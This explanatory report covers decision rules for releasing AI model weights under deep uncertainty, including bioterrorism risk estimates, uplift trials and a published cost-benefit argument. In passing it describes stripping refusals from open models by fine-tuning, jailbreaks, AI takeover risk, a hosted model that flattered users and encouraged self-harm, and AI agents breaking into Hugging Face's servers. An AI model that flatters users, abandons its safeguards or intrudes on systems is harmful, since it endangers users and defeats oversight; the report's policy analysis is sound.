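# Decision rules for releasing AI model weights under deep uncertainty

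## The release choice and why it is hard to calculate

An AI model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model remotely, or it can publish them online for anyone to download. Publication is useful to many people, but it may also help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Nobody knows well how likely serious misuse is, and the developer cannot take the weights back if it happens. Decision theorists and policy analysts have developed several rules for choices like this, but the rules can lead to different choices even when the facts are the same.

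### Open weights and hosted access

A model has open weights when its developer has published the parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. People often call such models "open source". In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer "open-weight" because most of these releases leave out the training data and training code.

The alternative to releasing weights is hosted access, in which the model runs on computers the developer controls. Users send requests through a website or an API (an interface by which one program calls another) and receive only the output. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper. Some companies control the customer's dealings with the helper, he says, and others let the customer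 take the helper home.

Some options fall between keeping the weights private and publishing them, such as giving them only to vetted researchers. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's thesis at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) describes a spectrum from internal use to full publication, with one break at the point where the public can download the weights. Past that point, the developer can no longer update its filters, monitor how people use the model, close accounts or shut the service down.

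A developer might give that up partly because users gain what it loses. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. Researchers can study the model's internals, which an API does not expose, and small firms can adapt it to a language or trade the developer never had in mind. Open weights can also help defenders against cyberattacks. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, Hugging Face used open-weight models for its investigation because the safeguards on advanced closed models wrongly treated its reverse engineering as an attack. Any sensible calculation has to include these gains as well as the harms.

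### Why publication is permanent

After releasing a model's weights, a developer can ask Hugging Face to take the file down, but people who already have copies can pass them on. The US telecommunications agency NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7b in its report on models with widely available weights. The French company Mistral AI published that model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point to shut down. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. If the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with open weights and more than 3 million downloads a month, the company could not have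 recalled it.

This problem is somewhat smaller for the largest models. They need data-centre hardware, so legal pressure on the companies that rent it out may have some effect. Tse and colleagues also think that harmful modification of frontier models is mainly a danger from well-resourced groups. But they add that such a group can remove the safeguards once and republish the model, and less skilled people can then use it too.

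Once the weights are released, users can also remove the model's safeguards. A hosted model usually sits behind filters that screen requests and answers, but someone who runs the weights privately can leave the filters out. The developer also trains the model itself to refuse certain requests, but fine-tuning, a short course of further training on new examples, removes these refusals. Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, but according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse their techniques. A search on Hugging Face for "abliterated", the usual word for a model stripped of its refusals, returns more than 8,000 models.

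The most promising exception is to filter hazardous material out of the training data. The model then never learns the dangerous skill, so there is no suppressed skill for a user to restore. Tse and colleagues rank this among the most durable defences available, though a user can still give the model the missing information at run time. Casper and colleagues report that filtering clearly reduced biological-risk knowledge in some experiments but did nothing useful in a test on gpt-oss.

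Hosted models also carry risks. People trick them with adversarial prompts, and some developers sell fine-tuning, which customers have used to override the safety training. But the developer can notice misuse and respond. Anthropic recently found people using its hosted model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned the accounts. A developer that releases the weights can't monitor misuse this way, because the model runs on hardware the developer never sees. It therefore loses the means to stop misuse and most of its chance of finding out that the release was a mistake.

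All this makes the choice lopsided. A developer that starts with hosted access can publish later, while a developer that publishes can't go back. (How much that flexibility is worth depends partly on what other developers do in the meantime.)

### Marginal risk

A published model could help a criminal without making the world more dangerous if the criminal could have got the same help from a search engine. Most of the debate is therefore about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) established the concept in the debate. Some of the same researchers had already urged its use in a policy brief, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness in AI.

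Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment into six steps. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes how much of that harm already happens without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties in the assessment. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security holes automatically, because attackers and defenders had used such tools for years. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models could produce images of a specific person and needed little skill to use. Both judgements concern the models of early 2024 and are now much more dated than the method, especially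 the one on cybersecurity.

Measuring a model's risk against a baseline has known weaknesses. Someone has to choose the baseline, and Zhang notes that analysts often find it hard to establish a shared one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that if each developer compares its model only with the last one published, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. NTIA adds that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to distribute another.

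Even with a perfect estimate of marginal risk, a developer would still need some other way to decide whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues state that their marginal-risk framework has no mechanism for weighing benefits against risks, ignores what society loses when a developer does not publish, and leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

The obvious way to decide whether to release model weights is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. This works well for a casino or a fire insurer, but whether it works for model weights depends on whether people can measure the probabilities. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where they can and "true uncertainty" for cases where they cannot. A fire insurer has decades of records about fires, but nobody has such records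 about the misuse of a model that does not yet exist outside one company.

Policy analysts now use the broader term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the probabilities or the model linking actions to results. Much of the work on it comes from RAND, a US research organisation. RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) proposed that planners ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes in its definition. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a climate-economics paper, notes that other literatures use "Knightian uncertainty" or "ambiguity" for much the same condition.

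The release of a capable model seems to fit this description on every count. Experts disagree about the causal link between release and harm. Better advice from a model may lead to more attacks, or would-be attackers may fail for other reasons, such as a lack of laboratory skill. Experts also disagree about the probabilities and about values, since some worry mainly about mass casualties and others about a handful of companies controlling a general-purpose technology.

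More research will narrow some of this uncertainty, but most studies of what models can do use models that developers have already released. NTIA warns that the evidence needed to justify holding a model back might therefore arrive only after its release. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that historical data on rare and severe harms are sparse or absent, which leaves analysts to ask experts for their judgement. Experts can give a figure, but it can hide the uncertainty behind it and look more precise than it is, a problem that Ziosi and colleagues note with risk scores generally.

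### A worked example

The following case is invented, and so are all its numbers. A developer has trained a new model and has three options:

- **Release**: publish the weights now.
- **Stage**: offer hosted access for a year while testing the model, then publish the weights unless the tests find a serious danger.
- **Withhold**: offer hosted access only.

The developer doesn't know whether the world is in the Harmless state, where the published weights enable no serious misuse beyond what people could do without them, or the Dangerous state, where they enable some. The probability of Dangerous is p. Each cell of the table gives a payoff, which is the value of an option's result in that state, with today's world set at zero. The units are arbitrary, so only the relative sizes of the payoffs matter.

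| Option | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release | +100 | −900 |
| Stage | +70 | −45 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

Release brings the full benefit in a harmless world and a loss nine times as large in a dangerous one. Stage reduces the benefit by 30 points because everyone waits a year. Withhold changes nothing in either world, since hosted access is neither a gain nor a loss in this example.

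The −45 needs explaining. It assumes that a year of testing finds a real danger 95% of the time, in which case the developer keeps the weights and the payoff is 0. In the remaining 5% the tests miss the danger, the developer publishes, and the full loss follows:

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−900) = −45

So the table contains a risk in Knight's sense inside a problem of deep uncertainty, because the example treats the 5% as known and p as unknown. Fixing the 5% leaves the example with only one unknown. Real developers don't know this figure, and 95% is probably too optimistic. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

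Stage is a realistic option all the same. Tse and colleagues describe how GLM-5.3 came out: vetted security partners examined the model in controlled settings, wider access and an API followed, and the full weights came last, after the safety evaluations. (The model's developer, Z.AI, co-wrote the framework, so this is a company's account of its own conduct.)

### What a decision rule needs

A decision rule is a procedure for choosing an option from a table like this one. Expected value averages each option's payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of the states, and picks the option with the highest average. Maximin picks the option whose worst payoff is highest. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap in a given state between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in that state.

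If p is 1%, the best choice is Release under expected value, Withhold under maximin, and Stage under minimax regret. Three people could therefore agree on p and every number in the table and still recommend different options. Only expected value uses p, which is why *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-economics models, presents maximin and minimax regret as methods for cases where nobody can assign a particular probability distribution.

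Rules that do without p still need assumptions. Before anyone can apply one of these rules, someone has to list the options and the states and put the payoffs on one scale. That last step is hard when the harms range from financial loss to mass death to the erosion of public trust, and Ziosi and colleagues doubt that such harms are easy to compare, let alone add up.

The list of states matters just as much, as the −45 shows. Suppose the analyst splits Dangerous into two columns, one where testing would catch the danger and one where it would miss it. Nothing about the world has changed, but Stage now has a payoff of −900 in the second column, and the minimax regret choice changes from Stage to Withhold. Release still has the highest expected value at 1%, because the split doesn't change the averages.

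## What is known about the probability of serious misuse

The running example does not specify p, the probability that published weights enable serious misuse. No test of a model can measure p directly, because p depends on what people do with the model as well as on what the model can do. An analyst has to calculate it from estimates of how capable the model is, how much it helps a real attacker, how many people would attack, how often they would succeed, and how much harm would follow. Some of these estimates have good data behind them, but others are mostly judgement. Because the analyst multiplies them, one very uncertain estimate makes the product very uncertain.

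### A chain with numbers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, worked through such a chain for one threat. It concerns a "lone wolf", meaning one person or a group of up to five with no state or terrorist organisation directing them, who makes a virus and causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The model multiplies six factors:

actors × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × escalation × deaths = expected deaths per year

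Actors are people with some relevant education and enough money for the equipment. Laboratory success is the share of them who could make a known virus if they had the equipment and nobody interfered. Operational success is the share of those who could still do it if they had to obtain materials and avoid detection. The attempt rate is how many of the capable people try in a given year, and escalation is the chance that a released virus starts an epidemic.

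Righetti compares today's baseline with a future in which AI passes two thresholds. The first is that, in a randomised trial, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. The second is that AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national-security judges rates as satisfactory. The table gives the central values, with arrows showing the changes due to AI, and Righetti's rating of the evidence. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

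| Factor | Biology PhDs with lab training | Science graduates | Others | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | High |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% | Low |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% | Medium |
| Attempts per million capable people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 | Low |
| Chance of an attack per year | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% | |

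Adding the three groups gives a yearly chance of an attack of about 0.8% at baseline and 5.7% with AI help. Righetti gives an attack a one-in-five chance of becoming an epidemic, which brings the figures down to about 0.16% and 1.1%. A simulation that draws each factor from a range gives nearly the same middle values, 0.15% and 1.05%. But the 90% intervals are wide: 0.02% to 1.4% at baseline, and 0.15% to 12.75% with AI help. (Righetti's summary tables label operational success as the share of people who would be caught, but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed.)

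At baseline, the PhDs account for about three-quarters of the attack risk. With AI help, science graduates account for most of it because there are so many of them. The number of people who could make a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk of an epidemic rises only sevenfold because the newly capable people are less inclined to try than the PhDs. The sevenfold figure depends on Righetti's guess that the attempt rate outside the PhD group would double, since more people will try something they expect to work. Without the doubling, the risk of an epidemic would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

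The estimate leaves out states, larger groups and weapons such as anthrax, so Righetti suggests treating it as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI systems that pass these thresholds. It also leaves out cyberattacks, which would need a separate estimate.

### How much a model helps

Capability is the easiest link to measure. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions about why a laboratory experiment went wrong. OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top-performing virologists on it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Developers can also deliberately train a model for misuse before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to see how capable a hostile user could make it.

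But benchmarks test models on questions written by experts. A novice may not know what to ask, or notice when the answer is wrong. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, found the existing studies to be early, often speculative, or limited in their methods. Since then, researchers have run uplift trials, which give some people a language model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do.

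Two such trials from 2026 support different conclusions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers work done entirely on a computer. Scale AI, a company whose researchers took part, reports that non-experts with language models outperformed the internet-only group on nearly all tasks and domain experts on several benchmarks. Nearly 90% of participants said the models' safeguards were no real obstacle to getting sensitive information.

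The advantage was much smaller in laboratory work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no protocols or training in the techniques. One group had the internet without language models, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

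The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The group with models did better at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. More people in that group also completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

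The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To get more from the data, they pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that a model multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are consistent with anything from a moderate reduction in success to more than a doubling, but they make a tenfold increase implausible.

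The trial also does not rule out the kind of effect that Righetti, one of its senior authors, modelled. For the core tasks, the 95% interval on the ratio of the two success rates extends up to 2.62. A ratio that high would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, a gain of just over 10 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the trial's tasks differ from those in Righetti's scenario and some were simpler than the real work.

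Other features of the trial make its results hard to apply to a real attacker. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a lone attacker would have to assemble. But they worked four hours a day, could not study at home and had only eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The models tested are now more than a year old.

Open-weight models usually trail the best hosted ones, so evidence about hosted models indicates what users will soon be able to download. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the lag is six months to a year. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, estimated it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the lag is similar in biology, open-weight models as capable as those in the trial were available by mid-2026 at the latest.

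A short lag also means that an attacker who can't download one model may soon find another. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) assumes that an attacker without access to the model finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that the attacker still has no substitute after t years is then e^(−λt), which is also the share of the model's capability that publication adds for that attacker at that date. Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, so after one year publication adds about 39% of the capability. For an opportunist who would never look for a substitute, λ is close to zero and publication adds nearly all of it. An analyst therefore cannot use one figure for how much a release helps every kind of attacker.

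### Who would try, and what would follow

Very few people want to start an epidemic, but it is very hard to estimate how few. Righetti estimated the rate of attempts among science graduates in several ways. The estimate was about 0.01 attempts per million people per year based on past attempts at chemical, biological and nuclear terrorism, and about 0.1 based on assassination plots against US presidents. An estimate based on the number of people with relevant extremist beliefs went as low as 0.00002, while some forecasters' answers went as high as 100. Righetti settled on 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3.

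Public records don't help much, because the police don't have to report every plot they stop. The US has about 0.3 public incidents a year involving ricin, a poison that would-be attackers have sought for decades. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number of would-be attackers was above 10 a year.

Righetti also estimates the chance of operational success by comparison with other difficult crimes. Two of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War injured their target, while 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded. Neither crime is much like building a secret laboratory, and Righetti uses the two rates only as lower and upper limits.

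Estimates of whether a released virus would spread also rest on expert opinion. Righetti multiplies a 40% chance that a known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that it takes hold, then rounds the result up to 20%. In the survey behind the model, experts split into two groups over whether such a design exists, so an average of their answers would describe a position that few of them hold.

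There is plenty of data on the number of deaths, since natural epidemics are a reasonable stand-in. However, the expected harm can change several-fold depending on how one treats extreme events that have hardly ever happened. Most of the sources Righetti compared imply an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, and much of that comes from a small chance of an event that kills more than 100 million people. Without those events, the average drops to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

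### What forecasters expect

Researchers can also ask people for the final probability directly instead of multiplying factors. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when experts were asked to assume that AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

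Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but o3 reached it within months of the survey. One could argue that the experts' own answers therefore already put the risk at 1.5%. It is also possible that they overestimated how much the test matters and would lower the 1.5% estimate after seeing a model pass it. A later survey gives some support to the second reading.

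That survey accompanied the wet-lab trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 77 forecasters predicted the trial's result and estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, deliberate or accidental, in 2028. Their median estimate of that risk was again 0.3%, even though o3 had passed the virology test by then. The people and the exact question had changed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

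Forecasters disagreed widely around that median. A quarter of them gave 0.005% or less, and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold gap between the quartiles. Knowledge of the subject did not make forecasts of the trial more accurate. The median forecaster expected 27% of the group with language models to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists expected 40% and superforecasters 16%. Together with the surprise over the VCT, these forecasts show that experts have recently underestimated how soon models would do well on tests and overestimated how much they help beginners.

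When the forecasters learned the trial's result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if a future trial found that language models raised success fivefold, from 5% to 25%. The median estimate then rose to 0.7%. So in the forecasters' view, a fivefold gain in laboratory skill would only roughly double the outbreak risk, because lack of skill is only one of several obstacles to an attack. Their estimates were also closer together the second time, though they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's result.

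In the 2025 study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and at 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. The first would legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The second, as the Forecasting Research Institute describes it, would require frontier models to stay proprietary and have protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). A developer that publishes the weights of such a model gives up the second safeguard and depends on governments to impose the first.

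### Why more testing leaves a wide range

With enough money and time, researchers can resolve some of the uncertainty about misuse. A larger trial with current models would narrow the estimate of laboratory success, as would a trial with more skilled participants. Zhang points out that evaluators often leave the attacker unspecified, and a result for undergraduates is weak evidence of what a trained team could do. Researchers could also test how well screening works by placing real orders for suspicious DNA under controlled conditions.

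Even a perfect trial would leave the final answer very uncertain, because Righetti's 90% range for the attempt rate spans a factor of 100. Waiting for the historical record to settle the matter won't work either. If the yearly chance of an attack that causes an epidemic is 0.15%, the chance of seeing none in 30 years is about 96%. If the yearly chance is 1%, the chance of seeing none is still 74%. Thirty years without such an attack would therefore barely help distinguish the lower risk from one almost seven times as large.

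Attackers also respond to events, so a rate measured today may be wrong next year. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, and Righetti notes that publicity about a weapon may inspire people to try it. After an open release, misuse may add nothing to the data because, as Tse and colleagues note, the developer can't trace an incident to its source.

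NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* points out that testing can examine a model's technical capabilities but can't show in advance the many ways people will use it. NTIA concluded that it could not say whether open weights add more risk than benefit overall.

### The range for p

The published figures are all yearly risks for the whole world, whereas p in the example is the marginal risk of one release. Multiplying the increase in yearly risk from the release by the time until attackers would have found a substitute anyway gives a rough estimate of p.

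With the 2025 experts' figures, the annual probability rises by 1.2 percentage points, from 0.3% to 1.5%, so a release that gives attackers the capability one year early adds about 1.2 points. With the later survey's increase of 0.4 points and a substitute only three months away, the release adds 0.1 points. At the upper end of Righetti's interval, nearly 13% a year, a release one year early adds more than 10 points. All three calculations count only biological attacks and assume that the release gives attackers the full capability.

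The running example therefore lets p lie anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, as an illustration rather than an estimate. Someone who shares the views of the most sceptical quarter of forecasters would start the range lower, and someone who also fears cyberattacks might extend it higher. The largest value is a hundred times the smallest, and the evidence gives no agreed way to weight the values in between.

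## Expected value: weighing outcomes by probability

Expected value reduces each option to one number, the probability-weighted average of its payoffs:

expected value of an option = Σ (probability of state × payoff in that state)

According to Bradley's *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, Blaise Pascal arrived at the idea of expected value while working on a gambling puzzle. It is still the standard rule for choices with uncertain results, but it needs a single figure for the probability p, which the evidence on misuse does not supply.

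### The calculation for the release example

With a probability p of Dangerous and 1 − p of Harmless, the three options come out as follows:

- Release: 100(1 − p) − 900p = 100 − 1000p
- Stage: 70(1 − p) − 45p = 70 − 115p
- Withhold: 0

Release and Stage have equal expected value when 30 = 885p, so p is about 3.4%. Stage has an expected value of zero, the same as Withhold, when p is 70/115, or about 60.9%. Release is therefore best when p is below 3.4%, Stage between 3.4% and 60.9%, and Withhold above 60.9%.

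| p | Release | Stage | Withhold | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0 | 69.9 | 0 | Release |
| 1% | 90.0 | 68.9 | 0 | Release |
| 3.39% | 66.1 | 66.1 | 0 | Release and Stage tie |
| 10% | 0 | 58.5 | 0 | Stage |
| 60.9% | −509 | 0 | 0 | Stage and Withhold tie |

The first threshold falls between 0.1% and 10%, so people whose estimates lie in that range can agree on every payoff and on the rule but still disagree about whether to release the weights immediately. Withhold is never the best choice in this range. Without Stage, Release would be at least as good as Withhold at every probability up to and including 10%, so immediate release looks bad in the upper part of the range only because testing first is an option.

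An analyst who is unsure about p can spread weight over its whole range. Both formulas are linear in p, so only its average affects the comparison. Suppose two analysts both say they know only that p lies between 0.1% and 10%. The first treats every value in that range as equally likely, which gives an average of 5.05%, and Stage wins by 64 to 49. The second spreads the weight evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that p is as likely to lie between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. The average is then about 2.1%, and Release wins by 79 to 68.

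The first threshold also depends on how good the tests are. If a year of testing caught only half of real dangers instead of 95%, Stage would be worth −450 in the Dangerous state and the threshold would rise to 6.25%. Worse tests favor Release because waiting for them achieves less.

### Why use the average at all

One argument for maximizing expected value is that it does well in the long run. A gambler who plays the same game thousands of times will almost certainly average close to the expected value per game. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that people make many important decisions only a few times, with different odds each time and results that may not be independent. Releasing a model with dangerous capabilities is that sort of decision. If it goes badly, later good releases may not make up for the loss.

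The main argument for the rule therefore doesn't rely on repetition. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered a person choosing between lotteries with known odds. They proved that if the person's preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms, one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out the axioms, which in plain words are:

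- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: no outcome is so bad that the person would refuse every gamble that includes it, however small its chance and however modest the gain otherwise.
- Independence: if two options give the same chance of the same result, that shared part makes no difference to which one the person prefers.

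Leonard Savage extended the argument in 1954 to choices where nobody supplies the odds, which is closer to the developer's position. He used six axioms. The first combines completeness and transitivity. The second, the sure-thing principle, lets a person ignore any state in which two options have the same result. Under the third, a person ranks outcomes the same way whichever state occurs. Under the fourth, the size of the prize doesn't affect which event a person chooses to bet on. The fifth requires only that the person prefer something to something else. The sixth works much like continuity. It says the states can be divided so finely that changing the result in any one piece, even to something terrible, would not reverse a preference. A person who satisfies all six axioms acts as if they had a definite probability for every state and maximised expected utility.

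Savage's theorem gives the developer a reason to assign some probability p, but it doesn't determine its value. A developer that puts p at 0.1% and another that puts it at 10% can both satisfy every axiom.

The theorems also concern utility, which need not be proportional to money or lives saved. A developer that considers the loss in the Dangerous state more than nine times as bad as the benefit is good should set the loss above 900. A developer can therefore be very cautious and still use expected value, as long as the payoffs reflect that caution.

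Some people reject the axioms. Continuity seems wrong to anyone who would not risk death for $10 at any odds, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note. The best-known violations are of independence. In one test, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble on 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain money. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under both options, the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33. Many of the same people then switch to the $2,500, even though the only change was to a part that the two options share. The economist Maurice Allais devised this kind of test in the 1950s. In a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky, 17 of 29 people showed the pattern, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive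 Decision Theory* (2017).

People who choose this way put extra value on certainty. They might refuse to publish a model when p is 1%, even though Release has the highest expected value, because withholding it rules out the disaster. Defenders of expected value call this a mistake, but many people keep to their choice even after hearing the conflict explained.

### A published estimate

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt weighed the costs and benefits of open weights for a real class of models. Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction, and its main worry was biological weapons. Greenblatt compared a world in which models with this ability had open weights to one in which they were available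 only as hosted models with good safeguards.

Greenblatt estimated about 100,000 extra deaths a year on average, mostly from a small chance of a pandemic as lethal as COVID-19. He put COVID's toll at around 30 million and the increase in the yearly chance of such a pandemic at "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points would add only 30,000 expected deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 would take about 0.33 points. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) uses an estimate of 22 million COVID deaths, which would raise the required increase to 0.45 points. Greenblatt may have been allowing for pandemics worse than COVID, or for one attack inspiring others, since his post mentions that both the number of deaths and the number of attacks could be much higher than usual.

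Righetti's model of lone attackers implies a lower toll. In that model, AI help raises the yearly chance of an epidemic by about 0.9 percentage points. At an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, that means 9,000 to 40,000 extra deaths a year. The model leaves out states and larger groups, so the two estimates are fairly close by the standards of this subject. A reader of Greenblatt's post compared its figure with deaths from past epidemics, which since 1900 have killed an average share of the population equivalent to 2.36 million people a year today. Another 100,000 deaths a year would be an increase of about 4%.

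Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, allowing for the wider economic damage of a pandemic, which puts the yearly cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset that cost, open release would have to raise world output by about 0.1% to 1% more than hosted access to the same models would. Greenblatt doubted this and concluded that open release would do net harm if these were the only effects.

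Greenblatt nevertheless judged that the benefits probably outweigh the harms, because open weights could reduce a different danger, that of AI systems taking control from humans. He put the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30%, and expected perhaps 20% of people to die from AI takeover and other causes. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study a model's internals, retrain it as they like and work with versions that don't refuse requests. Public releases also make more people aware of what AI can do.

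With 8 billion people alive, 100,000 deaths are equivalent to a 0.00125 percentage point (1 in 80,000) change in the chance that everyone dies. If a year of open weights lowers the chance of extinction by that much, it offsets all the expected deaths from biological attacks in that year. This counts only people alive now, and anyone who also values future generations would need an even smaller reduction.

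No experiment could detect an effect of that size, and nobody can be sure that it is a reduction. Greenblatt notes that open weights could also help people outside the companies make AI more capable, which would probably increase the danger. An increase of 0.00125 points would double the harm instead of cancelling it. The research benefit may also be small if outside researchers mostly work with small models, since a developer could publish those and keep the largest ones private. The number of deaths from bioterrorism is the most carefully estimated part of the calculation, but it therefore has little influence on the verdict. The verdict depends mostly on a judgement about AI safety research, which Greenblatt says the post does not fully justify.

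Greenblatt thought release probably had the better expected value, but he did not advocate it. He described it as paying "a large tax in blood" for a very uncertain reduction in a later risk, and thought that campaigning for other things would achieve more. He also thought a company would be acting aggressively and unilaterally if it imposed this harm on everyone, unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a representative citizens' assembly, had made the decision. A sum of deaths and dollars includes neither the better uses of campaigning nor the legitimacy of the decision. However, he advised people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against such releases, because they would make political enemies by opposing something that probably helps them.

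Greenblatt's practical recommendations depend much less on the takeover estimate. He guessed that removing virology data from a model's training might cut the biological risk by a factor of two or three, which by his figures would save 50,000 to 67,000 expected lives a year. Better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of capability. Both measures are worth taking on almost any view of AI takeover, provided they leave the model useful for safety research.

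The verdict applies only to a certain range of capabilities. Greenblatt expected open weights to become harmful overall once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 1.5 times, or copy themselves and operate without human help. The estimate also leaves out cyberattacks. When the Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* appeared, the AI industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year.

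### Are the probabilities invented?

Many people object that numbers like these are only guesses that look like knowledge. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1937 that we have no basis for calculating a probability for some questions, such as the price of copper twenty years ahead. The philosopher Jon Elster imagined asking a political scientist for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. The political scientist could give a number, but Elster doubted that anyone would act on it.

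Phillips-Robins answers, using an argument from the economist Milton Friedman, that people can't avoid probabilities because they have to make choices. Someone who takes the New York subway to work is behaving as if the probability of a terrorist attack on it that day is very low, even if they say nobody can put a probability on it. A government that does nothing about a risk has also made a choice, in effect betting that the downsides of acting would outweigh the benefits.

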